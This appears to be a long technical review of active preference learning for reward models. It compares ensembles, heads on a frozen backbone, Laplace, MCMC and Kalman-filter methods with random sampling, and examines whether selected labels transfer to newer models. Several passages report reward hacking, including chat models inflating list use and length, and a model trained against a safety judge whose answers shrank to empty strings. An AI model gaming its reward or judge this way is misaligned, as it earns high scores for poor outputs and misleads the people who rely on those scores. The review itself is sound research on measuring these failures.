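The experiment could have missed a modest gain. The 417-million-parameter model trained on the whole pool of 93,000 labels agreed with the labellers on 61.8% of test comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 points either way. If the runs with 4,096 labels varied as much, two methods would have to differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be significant. That is almost a third of the 11.8 points by which the model trained on the whole pool beat guessing, which gives 50%.

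### Comparing disagreement with true error

The failure had three possible causes. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates could be poor, the scores could use good estimates badly, or the comparisons could all be about equally informative, in which case no method could beat random sampling. Gleave and Irving tested the estimates directly.

A human label records one person's choice, not the probability that people in general prefer a summary, so we can't use it to measure how far a predicted probability is from the truth. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from this "oracle" and trained ensembles on some of them. For each comparison, they could then calculate the true error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and compare it with the variance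 of the members' probabilities.

Suppose the oracle gives a summary a 0.7 chance of being preferred. If every member of the ensemble predicts 0.5, the error is about 0.12 bits but the variance is zero. If half the members predict 0.3 and half predict 0.7, the average is still 0.5 and the error is the same, but the variance is 0.04. Selecting summaries by variance can find an error when the members disagree, but not when they all make the same wrong prediction.

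The measure of success was the rank correlation between variance and error, which is 1 if both rank the comparisons in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. If both quantities were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement had the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

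The same models were well calibrated. When they gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. This is consistent with the weak correlation because, as Bae and colleagues pointed out, a weak model can be well calibrated and still be about equally unsure of every item.

Ensembles of thousands of models probably wouldn't be good enough, although Gleave and Irving suggest they might be, since the correlation rose with the number of members. If the members' probabilities are roughly normally distributed, the relative error in a variance estimated from M members is √(2/(M − 1)), which is 100% for three members but only 22% for 42. An ensemble of 42 therefore already removes most of the noise that extra members could remove. On a rough calculation, no number of members would lift the correlation much above 0.4, because adding members doesn't remove the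 errors they share.

Their explanation also implies shared error. All members started from one checkpoint, a saved copy of the pretrained model's weights. Fine-tuning has to stay near that starting point to benefit from it, which keeps the members alike. They did not test this by training an ensemble from several checkpoints.

They also acknowledge limits to the negative result. They studied only one task, judging summaries, and random sampling may be unusually strong there. They could choose only from pairs already in the dataset, and a system that generated new pairs of summaries on demand might find more informative ones.

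### Networks trained from scratch

The main evidence that ensembles can choose comparisons well comes from an earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Three small reward networks, each trained on its own random resample of the labels, predicted which clip a person would prefer. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and asked people to compare the pairs with the highest variance across the three predictions.

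Christiano and colleagues tested whether selecting by their uncertainty score helped by comparing it with random selection. The robot experiments used 700 labels and averaged five runs, and the Atari experiments used 5,500 labels and averaged three. Gleave and Irving count a benefit from uncertainty-based selection in around three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues call their score "a crude approximation" and report that it made the agent worse in some tasks.

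The contrast with the summaries fits the idea that a shared checkpoint causes the problem, but the two projects differ in other ways. In the experiment that tested random selection, a program labelled each pair of clips by comparing their true rewards, so the labels contained no errors. The pool also kept changing because the agent produced new behaviour as it learned, and an ensemble is more likely to disagree about behaviour it was not trained on. Finally, Christiano and colleagues measured the reward the agent earned, which depends on the agent's training as well as the accuracy of the reward model.

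Later work on simulated control has found gains of varying size. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), selection by disagreement helped a robot arm with some tasks, notably opening a drawer, but made no difference in others. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large, but also that random choice recovered most of the achievable performance.

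In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), selecting comparisons by ensemble disagreement beat selecting them at random on one simulated running task, whether the ensemble started with 25, 50 or 100 labeled comparisons. The gain was largest at 50. The paper's explanation is that 25 labels are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are already enough to train a good reward model.

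### Ensembles from different pretraining runs

If a shared checkpoint makes the members too similar, each member can be pretrained separately. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, a family of language models. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on human preferences, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, which they could group into ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds or only different fine-tuning seeds.

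On ordinary test data, the 25 models had similar accuracy. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged on outputs that a reward model had helped to choose. The response that one model scored highest in a set also scored highly under models with the same pretraining seed, but much lower under models with other pretraining seeds. Two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses in a set of 16 more than half the time.

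The separately pretrained ensembles also selected better outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues had each kind of reward model pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model then compared the pick with a summary generated without this selection. At the largest size, the pick won 90% of the time for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for one with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single reward model.

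This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, since members that started from the same checkpoint shared errors that separately pretrained members exposed. It does not show that a separately pretrained ensemble would choose better comparisons to label. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how well ensembles resist reward hacking, in which training exploits errors in the reward model to earn high scores for poor outputs. They found that members disagreed most on outputs unlike the training data, whereas a labelling pool often contains ordinary ones.

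Pretraining the reward models separately did not remove all of their shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model against the ensemble, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Both times, the members agreed that the change was an improvement. If such an ensemble were used to choose comparisons for a reviewer, every member would give a long list a similarly high probability of beating a short, correct answer. The variance would be close to zero, so the reviewer would rarely see the comparisons that could correct the mistake.

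Cost is the other obstacle. Few teams can afford to pretrain one large language model, let alone five.

### Many small heads on one model

Training only the last part of the network several times takes much less compute. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) does this, following earlier work on epistemic neural networks, a family of methods for making a network's output express its epistemic uncertainty. A single language model with frozen weights, called the backbone, turns each response into a list of numbers. Each of several shallow networks, called heads, then computes a reward from those numbers. The average over the heads is the predicted reward, and their standard deviation σ is the uncertainty.

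A head with 4,096 inputs and 128 hidden units has about half a million weights, so 100 heads have about 52 million, less than 1% as many as a backbone with 7 billion. The backbone also has to process each response only once, because the team can store its outputs and use them to retrain the heads and rescore the pool after each round of labelling.

Heads that learn from the same numbers and the same labels may end up nearly identical, so they need something to keep them apart. One option is a penalty that pulls each head back towards its own random starting weights. For a head that is a simple weighted sum, the share of the initial differences that survives training along any one feature is roughly

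λ / (λ + information),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the information is what the labels have revealed about that feature. With λ = 1, a feature that no label has tested keeps all of the initial disagreement. An evenly split comparison carries 0.25 of information if the two responses differ by one unit on the feature, so 36 of them carry 9, and a tenth of the disagreement is left. The heads then disagree mainly where labels are missing, which is the behaviour that query by committee needs.

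The uncertainty must also be measured for the comparison rather than for each response alone. Predictions depend only on the gap between two rewards, so two heads can give the same responses very different rewards and still predict the same preference. Suppose one head gives responses A and B rewards of 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both predict a 73% chance that people prefer A, even though the standard deviation of each response's reward across the two heads is 1.

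One of the selection rules that Melikidze and colleagues test would treat this pair as very uncertain. The rule sets limits on each reward at βσ above and below its average, where β is adjustable, and chooses the pair whose win probability has the widest range within those limits. With β = 1, the chance that A wins would range from 27% to 95%. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small training penalty that pushes the two rewards in each pair to sum to zero. Gleave and Irving also avoid it, because they calculated variance from probabilities.

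A penalty on the heads cannot add information that the backbone leaves out. If the backbone's output doesn't reflect whether a cited court ruling exists, all the heads will miss a false citation. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way as ensembles on outputs far from the training data. The committee in Melo and colleagues' study also had several heads on a shared backbone, and BALD alone did no better there than random sampling.

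### Laplace approximation, MCMC and subspace inference

Other methods train one network and then estimate which other weights would fit the labels almost as well. Laplace approximation measures how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The more steeply it rises in a given direction, the narrower the range of weights that fit the labels. The method represents the weights that fit with a normal distribution, narrow in the steep directions and wide in the flat ones, and draws as many reward models from it as are needed to compute the score.

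Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead takes a long random walk through the possible weights, spending more time at settings that fit the labels better. Unlike a single normal curve, it can follow distributions with several peaks, but it takes so many steps that researchers often apply it only to a network's last layer.

Normal distributions over weights are hard to use because of their size. Describing how every pair of weights varies together takes as many numbers as the square of the number of weights. That is about 25 million for a network of 5,000 weights and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ for Gleave and Irving's model. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let the weights vary in only 200 directions, which takes 40,000 numbers.

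To find the directions, they train the network on eight labelled comparisons, save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way, and extract the main directions in which the snapshots differ. They then track a normal distribution over positions in that small space with a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to follow a moving object from noisy measurements. Each new label shifts the centre of the distribution by

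gain × (label − predicted probability).

The gain is large when the distribution is still wide and the prediction is near 0.5, and small when the outcome looks certain. Each update uses only the newest label. A run took about 12 minutes, compared with almost 6 hours for Laplace approximation and 13 hours for MCMC, both of which reprocessed all the labels after each new one.

### Active against random for five methods

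Zhou and Biyik compared the Kalman filter with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, Laplace approximation and last-layer MCMC, running each method both with selected comparisons and with random ones. The 12 simulated control tasks involved walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and movement through mazes. The reward models were not language models but networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained from scratch. Each run started with eight labels and added 60, one at a time, from a pool of 150,000 pairs of clips. A program supplied the labels and was set to get roughly 5–15% of them wrong.

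All five methods chose comparisons by information gain, the same quantity as BALD. Zhou and Biyik used 12 seeds and scored each run by how well the reward model predicted 3,000 test comparisons, averaged over the run. The table shows scores relative to the Kalman filter with selection, which is set to zero. The random column is calculated from the differences they report, so its last digit is approximate.

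| Method | Random | Selected | Gain from selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | −0.25 | −0.21 | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Kalman filter | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selection helped the ensemble, Laplace approximation and MCMC, but not dropout. Zhou and Biyik conclude that their own Kalman filter did about as well with random labels as with selected ones. Even with random labels, it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with selected ones. The choice of learning method mattered more than the choice of labels, and the ensemble gained most from selection partly because it had more room to improve.

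The gains also depended on the score used to choose comparisons. When Zhou and Biyik chose them by disagreement, as Christiano and colleagues had done, or by entropy, selection no longer beat random choice for either the Kalman filter or MCMC. Good calibration did not predict a gain, as the Kalman filter and MCMC had the lowest calibration error over all the tasks but gained much less from selection than the ensemble did. Agents trained on the finished reward models performed similarly for all the methods.

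With crowdsourced human labels, every method fitted poorly and selection improved none of them. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labellers wanted different things.

One of Zhou and Biyik's experiments comes closer to a language reward model. They used a network pretrained on photographs to turn video frames into 512 numbers, fine-tuned it on 150 labelled comparisons, froze it, and ran the Kalman filter on the layers above. Selection improved results overall across three tasks, though the results varied from task to task. They say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of today's large language models.

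### Checking an ensemble before relying on it

A company with labelled comparisons from earlier work can run a version of the oracle test before it pays for more labels. It trains one reward model on all the old labels, treats that model's probabilities as the truth, draws artificial labels from them and trains the ensemble on a small share of these. It then measures, on 1,000 other comparisons, the correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error. The correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so the company could easily tell 0.36 from 0.6.

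The oracle should come from a different pretrained model than the ensemble if possible. If both come from the same one, the oracle will probably make some of the same mistakes, and the test would then count those as correct answers.

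## Does data chosen by one model help a different model trained later?

A company usually keeps its labels longer than the classifier that chose which answers to label, and it will want to train each new classifier on the labels it has already paid for. But the old classifier picked answers it was unsure about, and the new one may be unsure about others. In the largest test on text classification, data chosen by one model usually helped a different model less than random data did. Selected data has transferred better between models for finding names in text and classifying images.

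Lowell and colleagues call the model that selects the items the acquisition model, and a different model later trained on them the successor model. Suppose the acquisition model classifies chatbot answers by word frequencies. It gives "Delivery is free but returns are not" and "Returns are free but delivery is not" the same score, because both contain the same words. Its predictions for such answers stay uncertain, so the reviewer labels many of them. A successor that uses word order may learn the difference from a few labels and gain little from the rest. It may also lack labels for answers that the acquisition model classified with high confidence.

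### Every pairing of three text classifiers

Lowell and colleagues had each of their three text classifiers choose data, then trained the other two on it. Counting every selection method, dataset and training-set size gives 128 results in which the two models differed. The successor beat random sampling in 48 of them (37.5%), compared with 60.9% when models chose their own data. The published accuracies give this count by dataset:

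| Dataset | Transferred data above random | Average difference from random, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 11 of 32 | −0.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 19 of 32 | +0.1 |
| TREC questions | 8 of 32 | −0.9 |
| Customer reviews | 10 of 32 | −1.5 |
| All four | 48 of 128 | −0.7 |

The LSTM was the worst successor. Training it on the selected data beat training it on a random sample in only 9 of 40 results, and in none of the ten on film reviews.

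The largest loss came on customer reviews. A committee of LSTMs chose 20% of the pool, about 600 reviews, and a convolutional network trained on them reached 65.2% accuracy. The network reached 74.1% when trained on the same number of random reviews, and 70.6% when trained on half as many. Always guessing the more common label would be right about 64% of the time, so the network learned almost nothing from the committee's choices.

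That case is weaker evidence of coupling between a dataset and its acquisition model than it looks, because the committee's choices hurt every model. The support vector machine lost 7.9 points and the LSTM itself lost 2.6. The LSTM's score had less room to fall because it was only 68.0% on random data.

The coupling between selected data and the model that selected it is clearer on film reviews. With 20% of the pool labelled, the support vector machine and the convolutional network each did slightly better on data it had chosen by entropy than on random data, by 0.8 and 0.1 points. The LSTM scored 67.2% on random data, 67.0% on its own choices, 65.8% on the convolutional network's and 65.1% on the support vector machine's.

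In 15 of 16 named-entity recognition results, the successor did better when trained on the selected data than on a random sample, with gains of up to 1.6 points. The other result was a tie. This is likely because most words in a text are not names, so any reasonable model will be least sure about sentences with unusual names, and those sentences are useful to other models too.

### Similar representations, different accuracy

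Lowell and colleagues also tested whether training on data chosen by another model changes what a network learns about the texts. For each test item, they ranked all the other test items by how similar their internal representations in the network were to that item's. They then calculated the rank correlation between the rankings from a network trained on its own choices and those from the same kind of network trained on another model's choices. The average correlations ranged from 0.956 to 0.997, so the two networks arranged the texts in almost the same way. The correlation was 0.988 even for a convolutional network that reached only 65.2% on another model's choices, compared with 74.9% on its own committee's choices.

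These results are compatible because a classifier's accuracy also depends on its last layer, which draws a boundary between the classes. Suppose two networks place 100 reviews along a line in the same order, with 36 negative reviews below 64 positive ones, so their rank correlation is 1. If one network draws its boundary after the 36th review, it gets every review right, but if the other draws its boundary below them all, it calls every review positive and gets 64% right. Training on a selected dataset could easily misplace the boundary, for example if the dataset contains the two classes in the wrong proportions.

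The correlations may also be high regardless of how the data was selected, because both networks started from the same pretrained word vectors and a few hundred labels may barely change how they arrange the texts. Lowell and colleagues did not compare them with a network trained on randomly selected data, so there is no baseline for how high a correlation to expect. Retraining only the last layer on randomly selected labeled texts would help locate the fault. If accuracy recovered, the representations were good enough and the decision boundary was wrong.

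### Why no selected set can suit every successor

Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, argue that poor results from reusing selected data are a general problem, not just bad luck with one pair of models. Every selection method labels fewer items in some part of the pool than random sampling would, and some later model will need labels from that part.

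Their example has four clusters of items on a line. From left to right, they are positive with 1% of the data, negative with 49%, positive with 49% and negative with 1%. A classifier that can draw only one boundary does best by placing it in the middle, which gets the two tiny clusters wrong, for an error of 2%. It is least certain about items near the middle, so people label those, and they are the right labels for that classifier. A successor that can draw three boundaries could classify everything correctly, but it has few labels from the ends of the line. A random sample of 500 would include about five items from each tiny cluster.

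When van Tulder and Loog ran this experiment, the more flexible successor did worse trained on data the simple classifier chose than on random data, especially with few labels. They conclude that guaranteeing the chosen data will help a successor requires at least two conditions. The acquisition model must be able to represent every classifier the successor could learn, and the acquisition model's best classifier must be one the successor can learn. Only near-identical models are likely to meet both, and upgrading to a more capable model violates the first. A successor may still benefit on a particular dataset without this guarantee.

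Importance weighting is a partial remedy. The program picks each item at random with a known probability P and gives it a weight of 1/P in training, so a selected answer that had a 5% chance of being picked counts 20 times. On average, the weighted set then matches the pool. But weights can't add detail where there are few labels, and one odd item with a large weight can mislead the successor model. In tests on four public datasets with six kinds of successor, this method was sometimes much better than plain uncertainty sampling and sometimes worse than random sampling. In quite a few cases, removing the weights improved the results.

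### Whether similar models share data better

The closest parallel to reward modeling is an older study of parsing, Baldridge and Osborne's *Active Learning and the Total Cost of Annotation* (2004). A grammar often allows many analyses, or parses, of one sentence, and an annotator picks the right one. The study mostly used models that score each parse by a weighted sum of its features and convert the scores into probabilities. With two parses, the formula is the Bradley–Terry rule with a linear reward.

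They measured annotation effort by the number of decisions an annotator makes to find the right parse, since ambiguous sentences take more work. The table shows how many of these decisions it took to bring one model to each of three levels of accuracy with data from different sources. The relatedness column gives the rank correlation between the two models' orderings of the parses.

| Who chose the sentences | Relatedness | Cost to reach 65% | Cost to reach 70% | Cost to reach 73% |
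|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1.00 | 1,160 | 2,530 | 4,780 |
| Same type, mixed features | 0.84 | 1,660 | 3,760 | 6,840 |
| Simpler type, mixed features | 0.79 | 1,960 | 3,910 | 7,940 |
| Same type, meaning features only | 0.71 | 2,100 | 4,270 | 6,870 |
| Simpler type, meaning features only | 0.65 | 2,650 | 4,870 | 8,260 |
| Random sampling | – | 1,160 | 3,890 | 8,560 |

In Baldridge and Osborne's experiments, a model always needed more annotation effort to reach a given accuracy with data chosen by another model than with data it chose itself. Reused data took less effort than random data in one of the nine pairings at 65% accuracy, five at 70% and eight at 73%. Part of the disadvantage at lower targets arises because uncertainty sampling picks ambiguous sentences, which take longer to annotate.

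More closely related models generally shared data better in that study. Tomanek and Morik (2011), in *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, could not confirm this. They paired four kinds of classifier on five general datasets and five kinds on two named-entity datasets, averaging 20 runs. They scored each pairing by

(accuracy with the other model's choices − accuracy with random data) / (accuracy with its own choices − accuracy with random data) − 1,

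with each accuracy averaged over a stretch of the learning curve. A score of 0 means the other model chose as well as the successor itself, and −1 means its choices were no better than random. If random data gives 80%, the successor's own choices 84% and the other model's 83%, the score is 3/4 − 1 = −0.25.

On the general datasets, 15 of 60 pairings scored −1 or lower, and eight of them were on a single dataset. On the named-entity datasets, only four of 40 did, all with the same weak classifier as successor. In 14 of the 100 pairings, the successor did better with data the other model chose than with data it chose itself. How similarly two models ranked items by usefulness did not predict the score, but the score did depend on which of the two chose the data. On one dataset, a naive Bayes classifier chose better data for a decision tree than the tree did for itself (+0.48), while the tree's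 choices for naive Bayes scored −2.13.

The two studies may disagree because they measured success differently. Tomanek and Morik's score divides by the gain the successor gets from data it chose itself, so the score becomes unstable when that gain is small. If the successor gains 0.2 points from its own choices and loses 0.2 from the other model's, the score is −2. Baldridge and Osborne also compared models that were variations on one design. A developer can't rely on similarity between models to predict whether data will transfer, but neither study gives a reason to prefer a very different acquisition model.

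### Small models choosing for large ones

The clearest successes come from using a small model to choose data for a large one, which saves computation. Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *Selection via Proxy*, tested this with least confidence on three image collections and two sets of Amazon reviews. On CIFAR-10, the small network took about 30 minutes to train and the large one about four hours. The table shows the large model's error rate, in percent, with half of each dataset labelled, averaged over three runs:

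| Dataset | Random sampling | Chosen by the large model | Chosen by a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.3 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| ImageNet | 27.8 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Amazon reviews, one to five stars | 37.9 | 37.6 | 37.7 |

The small model's choices were about as good as the large model's on every dataset. On the star ratings, neither model's choices gained much over random sampling, and Coleman and colleagues do not count that as beating it. On CIFAR-10, the small and large networks' entropy rankings of the images agreed about as closely as those from two training runs of the same network, which explains why their choices were interchangeable there.

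These successors were more flexible than the models that chose their data, so van Tulder and Loog's conditions did not hold, but transfer still worked. The budgets were also much larger. Half of CIFAR-10 is 25,000 images, whereas Lowell and colleagues' classifiers had between 300 and 1,700 labels. With only 10% of the positive-or-negative reviews labelled, the large model had an error of 6.9% when trained on the small text model's choices, compared with 6.5% on a random sample and 5.8% on its own choices. Other models generally benefited when selection clearly helped the model that did it and labels were plentiful.

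### A new learner and new outputs

After people have labelled comparisons for a reward model, developers may build the next reward model on a newer language model, which is a new learner. They also train a chatbot against the reward model, and the chatbot then writes different answers from the ones people compared. The studies above mostly concern new learners, and none used comparisons of chatbot answers, so what follows is inference.

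Random data has an advantage for training a new model because it doesn't reflect the old model's weaknesses. Suppose the old reward model couldn't check arithmetic, and 600 of the 1,000 comparisons it chose depend on a calculation. If the new language model can already do arithmetic, it learns much only from the other 400 labels. If 5% of the pool depends on arithmetic, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 950 comparisons that don't. This matters whenever one model chooses data to train another, as in the ActiveUltraFeedback project.

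New outputs make random data out of date too. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the share of answers with lists rose from about 8% in the human data to 50% in the chatbot's new answers. If the answers in a pair are independent, about 147 of 1,000 random comparisons from the old data would set a list against an answer without one, compared with about 500 among the new answers. A selected set of 1,000 could hold more than 147 such pairs if the old reward model was unsure about lists. If it confidently preferred them, the set could hold fewer, and the new reward model would have few labels for the comparisons it now needs most.

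There is slight evidence that selection can help when the texts change. BAL-PM, Melo and colleagues' method, chose from a pool that included Reddit summaries but not news summaries, yet it saved a larger share of labels on the news summaries. But a new kind of source text is a different change from a chatbot learning to exploit a reward model's errors.

The remedy also depends on which change caused the problem. If it was the switch to a new learner, more labels from the old pool can fill the gaps. If the chatbot's outputs have changed, people need to compare its current answers, because more labels on old ones will help much less.

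### An experiment that would separate the two

An experiment can measure the two effects by training two reward models on the same data and testing both on old and new outputs:

| Reward model | Tested on outputs like those in the pool | Tested on a newer chatbot's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The one that chose the data | Whether selection works at all | Effect of new outputs |
| One built on a different language model | Effect of a new learner | Both effects together |

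The researchers would let the acquisition model choose a few thousand comparisons from a large pool of human comparisons. They would also draw a random set of the same size, with one comparison per prompt, and train both reward models on each set. The newer chatbot should be trained against an earlier reward model, since that produces the kind of change a real project faces, and people should provide new labels for its outputs.

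Each cell of the table would hold the accuracy with selected data minus the accuracy with random data. If the gain is 2 points in the top left and zero in the bottom left, the selected data helps the model that chose it but not a different model. If there is still a gain in the bottom left but none on the newer chatbot's outputs, the selected labels help only with the old outputs. A gain in the bottom right would matter most to developers, because it would mean that the selected labels are still more useful than random ones after both the model and the outputs have changed.

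By the earlier calculation, detecting a 2-point gain can take about 1,960 test comparisons. Detecting a 2-point difference between two such gains takes about twice as many, so each test set needs nearly 4,000. At Gleave and Irving's estimate of five minutes per comparison, labelling the newer chatbot's outputs would take one person about eight weeks. If accuracy varied between training runs by 0.8 points, as it did for the largest models in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, the researchers would need at least five runs of each combination, and probably more with small training sets.

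## Has active selection beaten random sampling in preference training?

Several trials on language models have shown gains over random sampling, but in almost all of them the researchers were testing a method they had designed. Some of the largest gains came from labelling pairs of responses that the model predicted would differ clearly in quality, rather than pairs for which its predictions were most uncertain. When another group tested a method of this kind on newer models, it found no consistent gain.

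Many of these trials use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred response more likely and the other one less likely. The change in probability can then serve as a reward:

implicit reward = β × ln(probability of the response now / its probability before training),

where β is a constant. With β = 0.2, a response that has become 150 times as likely has an implicit reward of about 1. The gap between two implicit rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, so a team can score pairs with the language model itself.

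### Labelling the clearest pairs

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, trained two models of about 800 million parameters, one to continue film reviews in a positive tone and one to summarise Reddit posts. In each round, they drew 4,000 or 2,048 prompts at random and had the current model write two responses to each. GPT-4 then compared the responses in the 128 highest-scoring pairs, and the researchers retrained the original model on all the labels so far.

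They tried three scores:

- Entropy: how uncertain the model is about what to write for a prompt, estimated from eight sampled responses.
- Largest gap: the size of the difference between the two implicit rewards.
- Both: a shortlist of prompts by entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap.

Random sampling used randomly chosen prompts with two new responses each. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over nine runs. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the original model's text for film reviews, or to a summary written by a person for Reddit posts.

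| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Largest gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Reddit summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Reddit summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Entropy alone stayed within two points of random sampling at every size. Choosing by largest gap can't help in the first round, because every implicit reward is zero until training has changed the model, but after that it was one to six points ahead of random sampling. Its four-point lead on Reddit summaries with 512 labels is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The saving in labels was modest on film reviews, where random sampling needed 768 labels to reach an 88% win rate and largest gap would have needed roughly 600.

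Entropy may have done poorly partly because Muldrew and colleagues added up the uncertainty over all the words in a response, so the total grows with length. A prompt that calls for a long, routine answer can outrank one that calls for a short answer that is difficult for the model.

Muldrew and colleagues argue for choosing the pairs with the largest gap between the model's scores for the two responses, because this finds pairs on which the model is confidently wrong. In DPO, each label's effect on the model is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the winning response being preferred. If the model gave one response a 0.9 chance of winning, the scaling factor is 0.1 when the labeller agrees and 0.9 when the labeller disagrees. They found many confidently wrong predictions among the chosen pairs.

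But that argument is incomplete. If the labeller disagrees with a share e of such predictions, the average force is 0.1 + 0.8e. A pair the model rates at 0.5 always gives a force of 0.5, so confident pairs give a larger average force only if the model is wrong about them more than half the time. The gain more likely comes from clearly different responses giving the model more to learn from, or from GPT-4 labelling them more reliably. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

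### A test on newer models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues tested the combined score, entropy and then largest gap, on four newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were giving harmless answers, giving helpful answers and following general instructions. Random sampling drew pairs from the same newly generated responses. The judges were three reward models (Skywork, DeBERTa and Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. In each run, the same judge labelled the training pairs and then judged how often the trained model beat its starting version. They ran each combination of task, model, judge and selection method three times.

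Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit. The published win rates are less favourable than that, since random sampling was ahead in 17 of 27 settings:

| Judge | Settings | Random sampling ahead | Average lead of active selection, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models | 6 | 6 | −7.6 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | +0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | −4.5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | +7.5 |

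With a GPT-5 judge, active selection trailed random sampling most when Qwen3-1.7B was trained to give harmless answers. The model's win rate was 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones. Three runs are usually too few to compare methods, but here the standard deviation between runs was only about one point. With the full GPT-5 as judge, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 55% of the time after training on random pairs but only 49% after training on selected ones, so the selected labels did not improve it.

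The win rates from the other judges are harder to trust because models learned to exploit those judges. While Gemma-2B trained with Beaver, a reward model for safety, its average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, but its win rate rose above 70%, presumably because an empty answer can't be harmful. So a gain of 7.5 points with this judge is weak evidence that a model improved.

Oh and colleagues do see one possible use for active selection, preventing this kind of collapse. They measured each model's accuracy on seven standard tests before and after training. When Gemma-2B was trained to give harmless answers, random pairs lowered its average accuracy by 9.6 points with Beaver as judge and by 12.4 with DeBERTa, while selected pairs changed it by less than half a point. But selected pairs also led to large losses in other settings. Across all 27 settings, the average loss exceeded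 nine points in six with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. The spread between runs suggests that usually one of the three runs in each of these settings had collapsed. That would mean about six collapses in 81 runs with random pairs and three in 81 with selected pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training instead of 9. That is a large slowdown when a program supplies the labels. It would matter much less with human labellers, because the extra three minutes are less than the five minutes Gleave and Irving allow for a single comparison.

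The trial uses uncertainty only to choose prompts, although it is presented as a test of uncertainty-based selection. From the responses to those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap, which are the pairs the model is surest about. The result is therefore not evidence against BALD, choosing the least certain pairs, or methods that spread labels over many prompts. The trial also differs slightly from the method Muldrew and colleagues recommend, which uses the largest gap alone because adding entropy helped only on film reviews and requires more computation.

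### Choosing from 30 responses

ActiveUltraFeedback offers a much wider choice of pairs. For each prompt, Melikidze and colleagues collected responses from 30 language models in 12 families, which makes 435 possible pairs. Their reward heads on a frozen backbone, described earlier, scored the responses, and a selection rule picked one pair per prompt. A language model then rated both responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the one with the higher average became the preferred response.

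Melikidze and colleagues compared rules with different aims:

- The widest range, a rule they call InfoMax, picks the pair whose win probability is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible sets of rewards from the model and takes the best response under each.
- Double reverse Thompson sampling, one of their own rules, takes the best response under one set and the worst under another.
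- DeltaUCB, also their own, picks the pair with the largest gap when the first response gets the top of its plausible range and the second gets the bottom.

Suppose three responses have average rewards of 4, 3.8 and 1, each with a little uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling will usually pair the first two, while double reverse Thompson sampling will usually pair one of those two with the third.

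The researchers trained a reward model and a chat model on each rule's labels, both starting from a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They trained the chat model with DPO and tested it on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general answer quality. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in points. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the chat model and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

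| How the pair is chosen | Chat model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Widest range | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
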